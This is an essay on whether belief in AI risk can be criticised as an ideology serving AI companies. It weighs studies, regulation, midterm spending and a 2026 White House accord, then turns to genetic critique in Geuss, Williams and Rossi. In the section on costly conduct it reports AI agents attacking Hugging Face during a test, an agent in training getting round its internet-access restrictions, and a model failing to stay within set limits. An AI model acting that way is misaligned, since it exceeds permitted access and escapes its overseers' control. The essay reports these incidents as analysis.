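Nobody in this example has to plan the outcome. Each reviewer may sincerely find the congenial proposals more practical. The pattern would also be hard for those involved to notice, because 10 of the 40 projects the funders reject in the first round are congenial. But the ratio of congenial to uncongenial projects doubles each round, so after three rounds it is eight to one.

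The selection explains why most of the surviving projects are congenial, but not why any one researcher holds her view, since she held it before the first round. Similarly, in Cohen's example of the ten communities, the need for a religion explains why only believers survived, but they converted because of the prophet's looks.

We also cannot infer from the calculation whether the congenial projects are right. It uses only the renewal rates, so if funders choose by congeniality alone, the result is 89 per cent whether or not careful firms can build AI safely. Genetic criticism deals with the separate question of what a researcher in one of the surviving projects should conclude about her own belief.

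Honest reviewing could produce the same figures. If the congenial projects were better, good reviewers might renew twice as many of them. To tell the difference, someone could send reviewers pairs of proposals with the same methods and data but opposite conclusions, and see whether they still preferred the congenial one.

Even if they did, that might not show that the research survives because it serves capital. Suppose the funder is a company that renews projects because they help it win customers, and it pays for the next round out of the extra revenue. The benefit then feeds back into the funding, as Elster requires. Suppose instead that the funder is a rich retired teacher who owns no AI shares and renews whatever she agrees with. The table would look the same, and the companies might gain just as much, but their gain would not be why she renewed the research. A critic could reasonably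 object that one teacher has too much influence over research, but could not claim that the research exists because it serves the companies.

One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether ideas that hurt the companies spread as fast as ideas that help them. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic may conclude that governments should license a few careful firms or shut those firms down. If the belief spreads because it helps the companies, calls for licences should spread much faster than calls for a shutdown. If both spread equally fast, they are probably spreading for another reason.

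## Evidence on whether AI safety serves the companies

AI companies could benefit from AI safety in at least four ways. Talk of catastrophe may distract people from the harm AI already does, help large firms shape the law in their favour, or advertise their products. Safety research may also let companies offer voluntary promises in place of binding rules. A company could gain in any one of these ways without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

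### Distraction from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Its three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so they differed in topic but were similar in style.

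Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each. In Study 2, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely each was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In Study 3, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

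| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
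| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only result that suggests they distracted people from immediate risks is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those risks in Study 2, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Since Study 3 included no Britons, it can't rule out an effect confined to Britain, though there is no obvious reason to expect one. If anything, people who read about extinction in Study 1 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

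These experiments measured what individuals think after reading a few headlines. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for facial recognition. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open whether research funding and regulators' attention are affected.

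In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider institutions more directly. They reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

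They find little support for any of the four. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown.

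These examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Estimating that would require comparing how legislators spent their time before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, with another technology as a control. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples but doesn't refute them.

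Shifts in funding are easier to trace than shifts in attention. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. To show that this money came at the expense of work on present harms, a critic would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. At least some work on present harms has separate funders. For example, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gets grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the Luminate Foundation, among others. Evidence that such foundations had moved grants from work on bias to work on extinction risk would strengthen the critic's case considerably.

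### Shaping the law

An industry captures regulation when it turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for this. The technology is hard for outsiders to judge and a few firms hold most of the power, so those firms could use safety requirements to keep out smaller competitors. The paper warns about what captured rules could do and reviews proposals for preventing capture, but leaves open whether capture has occurred.

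The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, raises a similar worry using the economists' story of bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful, and the bootleggers wanted them closed because it was good for business. AI safety advocates are the Baptists in this account. The story suits functional criticism well because the Baptists can be completely sincere and still enrich the bootleggers. But it applies to AI safety only if there are companies that support the rules because they profit from them.

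Much of the industry has so far worked against regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who mainly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Only the last outcome fits easily with the idea that companies want strict rules against catastrophe to draw attention away from wages or privacy.

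Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, from lobbying to disregard for existing law. Of the eleven recurring justifications for capture that they recorded, the most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). None was that AI might be catastrophic. That is surprising if the companies use this fear to shape the law, especially since about a third of the articles from the study's main sample date from the months around the 2023 British AI summit, when politicians talked a great deal about catastrophe.

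Their study has weaknesses. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they had identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had compiled on regulation and capture, and the rest came from Reuters. The researchers don't claim to show what effect these mechanisms had on the law.

The companies' positions on legislation are mixed. In a 2024 letter about the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the immaturity of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500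 million in annual revenue, so it seems poorly suited to keeping small competitors out. A critic could reply that the law still served the companies, since a mild law may have headed off a harsher one.

OpenAI has mostly wanted the federal government to make the rules. In March 2025, it proposed that companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government be protected from state rules on frontier models. In September 2026, it called for binding national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). National rules could be stricter than current state rules, but OpenAI would benefit if they replaced fifty sets of state rules with a single, weaker set.

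Political committees linked to AI companies spent on opposing sides of this disagreement in the 2026 congressional elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that committees linked to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife among the largest donors to the best known of these committees, Leading the Future, with about $25 million between them. Anthropic partly funded Public First, which was on the other side. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

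| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Technology investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The two networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and the Anthropic-backed side spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. But two candidates who wrote major AI laws, one in California and one in Colorado, won seats with Public First's help. Leading the Future has a better record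 partly because it favours safe seats.

Some of the AI industry's richest backers have spent $54 million on candidates who favour lighter safety laws, which they would be unlikely to do if strict laws served the whole industry. The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against Anthropic. It already publishes safety frameworks and employs many safety researchers, so it would probably find it cheaper than its rivals do to comply with a law requiring these things. So far, though, it has had to spend a lot of money to get such laws.

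### Danger as advertising

The promotion charge is that a product said to be powerful enough to destroy the world must also seem worth buying, or at least investing in. Swoboda and colleagues report that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, as warnings of extinction became common. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. They point out that ChatGPT could explain both, since it attracted investors and also made people worry about AI.

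The charge is hard to test because warnings usually come with news about what a system can do. When a company announces that its new model is too good at finding security flaws to release in full, investors learn that the model is both dangerous and highly capable. If the company's value then rises, investors may have responded to the capability and ignored the warning. A better test would look at warnings that came with no news of a new capability, such as the 2023 statement, or show investors otherwise identical companies with and without the warning.

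Promotion seems a better explanation for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control, although the fear of losing control is at the centre of the AI risk belief. When a company warns that its model could help a criminal break into a bank, it suggests that the model could also help a bank find its weaknesses. But a warning that the model may not follow instructions describes a defect, and few firms would pay extra for an accounting program that might pursue goals of its own.

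By late 2026, public fear of AI had also become a problem for the industry. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed relevant rules, and 63 per cent would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of their homes. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's political committees were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Much of this hostility probably comes from power bills and hacking rather than from stories about extinction. But if the companies had set out to make people fear AI, their success came with public opposition to the data centres they want to build.

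Executives may now prefer a different message. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House to sign an agreement on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Promises in place of laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document. Besides Trump, its signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. They endorsed four layers of oversight:

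- controls inside each company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set up no common auditor and chose no single testing method. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the text mostly records what companies "believe" they "should" do, words no government lawyer would leave in an enforceable agreement. The former official compares it to the voluntary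 commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories write that each company is "committed" to the controls, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking that commitment.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) described this kind of arrangement a year earlier. Yew and Judge borrow from the legal scholar Tim Wu the idea that companies can reduce the burden of law either by avoiding existing rules or by influencing future ones. They argue that safety evaluations can influence future rules. If companies present testing as a young science that they understand best, regulators may leave them to set their own standards and promise to act only if a test reveals a problem. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests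 are useless. A test can catch a dangerous model and still help its maker persuade a senator that no law is necessary. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an AI safety research centre, so the criticism comes from people who take the subject seriously.

The accord fits their account well. Its four layers come from AI safety practices, and the companies agreed to them without accepting any new legal duty. None of the layers deals with wages, bias or copyright, so the accord also offers some institutional evidence for the charge that AI safety distracts from such issues. The survey experiments couldn't provide that kind of evidence.

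But a promise replaces a law only if there would otherwise have been a law. The accord leaves state laws in force, and its signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations later. Critics can test this when Congress or a state next considers a binding rule. The accord will have replaced the rule if companies tell legislators that it makes the rule unnecessary and the legislators drop the rule for that reason. If the four layers become law, the accord will instead have served as a draft for legislation.

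It is also unclear how much belief in AI risk motivated the signatories. Huang and Zuckerberg have never been known for fearing extinction from AI, yet they signed the same document as Amodei. After a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a company might want to look responsible whether or not it believed AI could cause extinction.

### Conduct that costs money

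Some of the companies' safety measures in 2026 look expensive. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and contemporary reporting by Axios, the company then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up its formal pledge to pause, but it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks.

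OpenAI went further after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

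The pauses show that OpenAI took the misbehaviour of its current models seriously, but not that it feared extinction. They are difficult to explain if warnings about loss of control are only marketing, since a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have little reason to withhold a finished product because of them. But even a company that dismissed superintelligence might have paused for legal and commercial reasons. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a second attack by a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and a much stricter law.

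The US government excluded Anthropic from defence contracts after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic evidently accepted a loss rather than drop those limits, which counts against the idea that its principles are only for show. The episode is weaker evidence that the company believes AI might escape human control, because the limits mainly concern what people might do with an obedient system.

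The other side of the argument had a setback too. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. It is not publicly known whether he had changed his mind about regulation or only about the committee.

### Whether a class can gain when a firm loses

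A Marxist can reply that capitalists may gain as a class even when one firm loses. In the nineteenth century, English factory owners fought laws that shortened the working day, but Marx thought those laws stopped them from wearing out the workers they all depended on. OpenAI might similarly lose an October launch while the owners of capital as a whole gained a public more willing to accept AI. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) also look beyond particular firms and argue that AI policy must confront capitalist interests rather than accommodate them.

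The reply is reasonable, but it can easily become unfalsifiable. A critic can say that a company releases a dangerous model for profit, or that it withholds the model to protect the legitimacy of profit. Anthropic's support for regulation and Andreessen's opposition to it could likewise both be read as serving capital. To avoid this, a critic has to meet Elster's demand and say beforehand who will benefit and when.

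She could do this by predicting which safety measures capitalists will tolerate. Presumably they will accept audits and board committees, which leave owners in charge of what they build and how fast, and resist an enforceable moratorium or public ownership of the laboratories. In 2026, six companies signed up to audits and none of them signed a binding halt, which fits this prediction fairly well. It would count against the thesis if large investors began to campaign for an international moratorium, or if a law passed because of belief in AI risk cut returns across the industry for years without producing any gain to capitalists that the critic had named in advance.

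The prediction is about policy, though, and the belief itself also seems to spread in forms that don't suit the companies. In the CNBC survey, 52 per cent supported a pause and 32 per cent opposed one. Demands that would hurt the companies are therefore popular, but the president rarely signs measures that meet them. If anyone is selecting ideas for their usefulness to capital, it is probably officials and executives, when they decide which of the public's worries to act on.

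Most of the evidence is therefore about whether the companies benefit from AI safety, and its strength varies. There is good reason to think that safety practices help companies argue for voluntary rules, some reason to think that safety laws would suit Anthropic better than its rivals, and very little evidence that fear of AI raises valuations or makes the public forget present harms. None of this shows that people believe in AI risk because the companies benefit.

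Anthropic is the most likely place to find the feedback mechanism that such an explanation needs. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were both early investors in the company. Anthropic and Amodei have also funded political campaigns in favour of safety laws. If customers choose Anthropic for its reputation for safety, and its owners spend some of the proceeds on spreading concern about AI, then that concern helps bring in the money used to spread it. A critic would still have to show that customers choose Anthropic because of this reputation, and not simply because they like the product.

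## Genetic critique and the test of reflective unacceptability

Suppose a critic did show that Anthropic's customers help pay for the spread of concern about AI. Someone who shares the concern could reply that finding out who paid to spread a belief doesn't refute it. To think otherwise is to commit the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of their experiments.

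In the chapter that Eagleton reprinted, Geuss grants that genetic arguments are fallacious when used against scientific statements. A defender of genetic criticism therefore has to show why they need not be fallacious when used against the looser bundles of beliefs, attitudes and habits that people live by. This is awkward for critics of AI safety, because "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" is a forecast, and evidence can count for or against it much as it can with a scientific statement. "A careful company ought to build it first" is a claim about who should hold power. Someone can hold both beliefs, and a history that discredits the second may not discredit the first.

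### Motives that a believer could not admit

Geuss imagines someone who has cultivated a habit of acting well for purely narcissistic reasons. If she admits this to herself, she may lose some of her enthusiasm. But the habit may still be the right one to have, and she can see that it is, so her bad motive gives her no reason to stop.

Geuss then describes a belief that rests only on a motive its holder could not acknowledge. A widow, for example, might blame the failure of her late husband's business on theft by his partner only because she can't bear the idea that her husband was incompetent. She can't tell herself "I believe he was a thief because it hurts to think otherwise" and carry on believing it as before. The partner may still have been a thief, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. Geuss admits that the words "could not" need more explanation than he gives them.

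He also distinguishes deluded beliefs from irrelevant ones. Beliefs that grow out of one class's experience may be relevant only to that class's problems. A warehouse worker may have no use for a researcher's beliefs about superintelligence, but that doesn't make the researcher deluded, and she can discover that they are useless to her without knowing their history.

### Coercion and the believer's own standards

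A belief like the widow's is "reflectively unacceptable", which means that the people who hold it would give it up, by their own standards, once they knew how they came to hold it. The term comes from a later part of Geuss's book, where he reconstructs Habermas's theory. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, trace the idea to pages 55 to 65.

Habermas adds a claim about coercion. The historian Quentin Skinner explains in The New York Review of Books that Habermas is concerned with beliefs that lead people to accept repressive institutions as legitimate or at least necessary. Habermas thinks it is rational to adopt such a belief only in what he calls the ideal speech situation, a completely free and unlimited debate where only the better argument counts. In his view, people acquire these beliefs under constraint but suppose they acquired them rationally, and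 only this mistake keeps the beliefs in place. A reader's review on LibraryThing quotes Geuss's summary that a reflectively unacceptable outlook "could only have been acquired under conditions of coercion".

That standard is very demanding, because nobody has ever formed a view about AI in completely free and unlimited debate. A critic who applied it would have to reject both the belief that AI is dangerous and the belief that it is harmless. Habermas also argues that a ruling class passes off its own outlook as everyone's, but Geuss replies that the outlook's origin is "at best a more or less reliable indicator" that the outlook misrepresents whose interest it serves.

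The English philosopher Bernard Williams kept the question about origins but dropped the ideal debate. According to his Critical Theory Principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power does not support that justification if the power itself produced their acceptance. To apply the principle, he asks whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

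Williams knew that power produces many sound beliefs. The state forces children to attend mathematics lessons, but the lessons show them how to check the results, and a teacher has no obvious motive for teaching false arithmetic. The case is different when priests who owe their authority to a social order teach that the order is just. Their pupils have no other way to check the claim, and they don't need to assume it is true to explain why the priests make it.

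An AI company has far less coercive power than a state, which limits how far Williams's principle applies to it. The company can dismiss an employee, but it can't compel the public to attend its lessons. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also distinguishes being influenced by power from being dominated by it. Some people accept a state's authority because its power over others is part of their social identity, so the state's power has produced their acceptance without being used on them. An engineer who trusts her company's leaders because she is proud to work at a famous laboratory may likewise be reasoning in a circle without having been coerced.

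### The argument in four premises

To show that someone's belief is reflectively unacceptable, a critic needs to establish that:

1. The person holds the belief because of a certain process.
2. She does not know this.
3. By her own standards, she would count that process as a bad reason for holding it.
4. She has no other sufficient grounds for it.

The first premise is hard to establish because people usually believe things for several reasons at once. An engineer's salary may depend on AI safety, and she may also have watched a model deceive its testers. To say that the salary explains her belief, the critic needs evidence that she would have thought differently without it. Sleat (2023), in *Against realist ideology critique*, adds that an interest in believing something does not automatically bias someone's reasoning. If it did, every belief that suited its holder would be biased.

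The second premise is often false. People who work in AI safety generally know who pays them, and someone who has thought about her incentives and kept her belief is not ignorant of them. The critic can answer that knowing about an influence in general is different from noticing its effect on oneself. A doctor may know that gifts from drug companies affect prescriptions and still be sure they have never affected hers. But then the critic has to show what this person has missed.

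The third premise raises the question of who decides what she would conclude. Skinner reports that many social scientists find this part of Habermas's theory authoritarian, because it lets the theorist claim to know people's minds better than they do. Geuss replies that outsiders sometimes do know better. A doctor can tell a patient what he needs, and a man who wants to spend all his waking hours drinking gin has good reasons to do something else. The reply works for gin because the harm shows up in the drinker's health. Whether a researcher would abandon a belief after learning its history can't be read from symptoms in this way, and she is usually in the best position to know.

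The believer's own judgment isn't a perfect test, though. Williams saw that almost any belief passes if we judge it only by the rest of what the person currently believes, while judging it by outside standards adds nothing to ordinary disagreement. He therefore suggests starting from people's present beliefs and imagining that they criticise these step by step.

One way to do this is to ask the person about somebody else. Suppose she says she would discount a geologist's denial of climate change because he works for an oil company. She has stated a standard, and the critic can ask whether it applies to her. If she gives a good reason why it doesn't, the critic should accept that the belief has passed the test. A critic who treats every such answer as further proof of self-deception makes the charge impossible to refute.

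The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy in the case of AI risk, because the arguments are in print. The philosopher Rebecca Clark raises this kind of objection to the version of ideology critique that Rossi and Aytac defend, saying that it can't undermine a belief as long as people can point to another justification for it. Rossi (2025) replies in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* that other justifications may be available but do little to explain why a belief is widespread. That is a fair reply about why many people hold a belief, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to keep believing it, since she can look up the other justification and assess it.

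The critic can still object that the other grounds may not be independent. If one foundation paid for the conference, the textbook and the reply to the textbook's critics, someone who consults all three is in effect relying on one source. Independent grounds have to come from something the suspect process doesn't control, such as an experiment that a sceptic could repeat.

### Three believers

A hypothetical employee in her late twenties works on safety at an AI company. Her salary, her shares and most of her friendships depend on the field. She believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that her company should be the one to build it.

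The critic should first find out whether the employee's belief came before her job. If she feared AI as a student and applied for the job because of that fear, the salary doesn't explain why she started to believe, although it might explain why she has never reconsidered. She may also have seen test results that would worry anyone. The genetic critique of her original belief is therefore probably weak, unless she knows those results only from summaries her managers write.

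Her second belief is harder to defend. She has heard the case for it mainly from people whose positions it justifies, who are rather like Williams's priests. She can test it by imagining an employee of a rival laboratory who argues just as sincerely that his company ought to win. If she would attribute his view to where he works, she needs evidence for her own view that he couldn't match, such as an outside comparison of the two companies' safety records. Without such evidence, she should give up the belief by her own standards, though she could remain just as afraid of AI.

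The same questions apply to an employee of a company that dismisses the danger, since he also has a salary and friends at work. A critic who applies the test only to people who worry about the danger has already taken a side.

A schoolteacher with no connection to the industry might become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She formed her belief by reading an argument and finding it convincing, which most people consider a good way to form one. The critic has to go further back and ask how that argument reached her when others did not. Perhaps donors paid for publicity, or the idea owes its appeal to the Californian circles in which it developed. Learning this might lead her to look for the best replies, but it wouldn't show that any step in the argument was wrong.

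Her weak point is her dependence on experts. She can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but probably not whether training tends to give AI systems unintended goals. She has taken someone's word on that question, so it matters how that person came to be speaking to her.

The third believer is a real person, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said then that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His reasons were technical ones. Language models seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person in far fewer connections than a brain has, and copies of a model can share what each one learns, which people cannot do.

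Hinton says he changed his mind because of what he saw the systems do, and few scientists would call that a bad reason. His career gave him a motive to go on thinking well of neural networks, yet he said that part of him now regretted his life's work. A critic might suspect a different motive, since an inventor may like to think his invention is important enough to end the world. But Hinton had that motive for decades while he thought the danger remote, so it doesn't explain why he changed his mind when he did. To support the charge, the critic would need to show that Hinton reached his view first and came up with the technical reasons afterwards to justify it.

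Unlike Hinton, a viewer who sees him on television may depend on producers' choice of guests to judge what experts think. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear the technology, and Yann LeCun did not. If producers invite only those who have changed their minds, the viewer will overestimate how far the experts agree, even if every guest is honest.

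### How much an endorsement is worth

A hypothetical calculation shows how someone should respond to learning that her experts were selected in a biased way. Suppose she initially gives a claim about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true. An expert then endorses it, and she thinks an endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

If 100 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, the expert endorses 60 of those (60 per cent) and 180 of the 900 false ones (20 per cent). Of the 240 endorsed claims, 60 are true, so the endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 10 to 25 per cent.

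She then learns that a company chose the expert because he would endorse such claims whether or not they were true. He would have endorsed all 1,000, and 100 of those are true. She should therefore go back to 10 per cent, not to zero, because she has lost a piece of evidence for the claim and gained none against it.

| What she knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond her starting estimate | 10% |
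| An independent expert endorses it | 25% |
| The company chose an expert who would endorse it anyway | 10% |
| There is an even chance that the company chose him this way | about 13% |
| Such experts endorse false claims twice as readily as true ones | about 5% |
| An independent expert endorses it, and she has a separate argument of equal strength | 50% |
| She keeps the argument but learns that the company chose the expert | 25% |

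Suspicion alone greatly weakens the endorsement. If she thinks there is an even chance that the company chose the expert, her confidence rises from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent, instead of 25, because an endorsement is more likely to come from an expert who always says yes than from one who is selective. For her confidence to fall below 10 per cent, she would need to think that experts like this one are more likely to endorse false claims than true ones. That is a much stronger accusation than bias, and showing that a company paid them would not establish it.

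The last two rows show why the fourth premise matters. Someone with a good argument of her own can discover that every expert she trusted was for sale and still be more worried than when she began. The calculation assumes that her argument is separate from the experts' opinions. If she learned it from them and can't check it, she has counted the same evidence twice.

### Ideology critique without moral premises

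Williams said that people who give up such beliefs gain freedom in its most basic sense, which is not being in someone else's power. Prinz and Rossi object that this brings in a moral premise. They argue that if a belief is objectionable because it rests on a violation of freedom, the violation is what justifies the criticism, and tracing the belief's origin is only a way of discovering it. They also worry that people's moral ideas may themselves be products of power, in which case a critic who relies on them could be using what she ought to examine.

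Prinz and Rossi propose to criticise such beliefs as unreliable instead. Journals don't let authors referee their own papers, even when nobody doubts their character. People likewise shouldn't judge a ruler by standards that the ruler supplied. Their example is Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state by appealing to common-sense ideas about private property. They cite historical work according to which ancient states established private property to make their societies easier to govern. If that is right, ideas about property are a poor independent standard for judging what a state may do.

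In later work, Rossi and Aytac argue that a belief is unwarranted when both a dominant group produced it, probably through reasoning biased by its own interests, and that group's power has protected the belief from challenge. Rossi gives the toy example of a patriarchal society in which people believe that "father knows best" because their fathers told them so.

Sleat argues that the two conditions give people only a reason to be suspicious, and that a belief that warrants suspicion can still be well supported. He also thinks that accusing someone of motivated reasoning assumes that she is wrong. When parents refuse to believe that their child takes drugs, we call it self-deception because the evidence shows that the child does. If the child didn't, there would be nothing to explain. So the critic has to argue about whether the belief is true, which Rossi and Aytac had hoped to avoid.

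Rossi's answer draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If motivated reasoning usually produces false beliefs, the beliefs that come from it are unjustified, even when they happen to be true. Similarly, someone who reads a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right still doesn't know what time it is.

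The invented calculation supports part of each position. Rossi is right that someone who learns that a source is unreliable should stop relying on it, even without proof that the resulting belief is false. Sleat is right that this leaves open whether the belief is true. The stopped clock, for example, gives its owner no evidence either way about whether it is a particular hour.

How far Rossi and Aytac's conditions apply to AI safety depends on which belief the critic targets. The belief in AI risk doesn't fit the second condition well, because nobody has managed to protect it from challenge. LeCun and wealthy investors attack it in public. The belief that a particular company deserves to lead fits better, at least inside that company, where the people who repeat it also decide promotions.

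Sleat also objects that by this standard the beliefs that support any hierarchy would count as unwarranted, since every dominant group has an interest in them. Rossi accepts that the argument counts against most hierarchies and replies that Sleat's objection is political rather than philosophical. A government regulator and a publicly owned AI laboratory are hierarchies too, and their officials would also have an interest in telling people that they could be trusted with the technology. In practice, then, a critic who wants to take AI away from the companies needs some way to prefer one hierarchy to another.

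Rossi doesn't claim to provide one. He says his approach helps people judge power without telling them what to do about it, and that they may still use moral commitments once they have checked where those commitments came from. A critic could therefore use his approach to show that an AI company's employees have poor grounds for trusting their leaders. To conclude that the leaders' power is unjust, she would have to say what justice requires.

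## Libertarianism, counterculture and the origins of AI futurism

Several critics have written histories of AI futurism, the expectation that intelligent machines will soon transform human life for better or worse. Anyone who wants to criticise the belief for its origins needs such a history. These accounts usually trace it from the hippies of northern California to billionaires.

### Hippies, free markets and computers

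In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to clear hippie protesters out of People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. Less than thirty years later, people who shared the protesters' tastes were reading the same magazine, *Wired*, as people who shared Reagan's economic views, and both groups looked forward to much the same future. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Barbrook and Cameron tried to explain how the two groups had converged.

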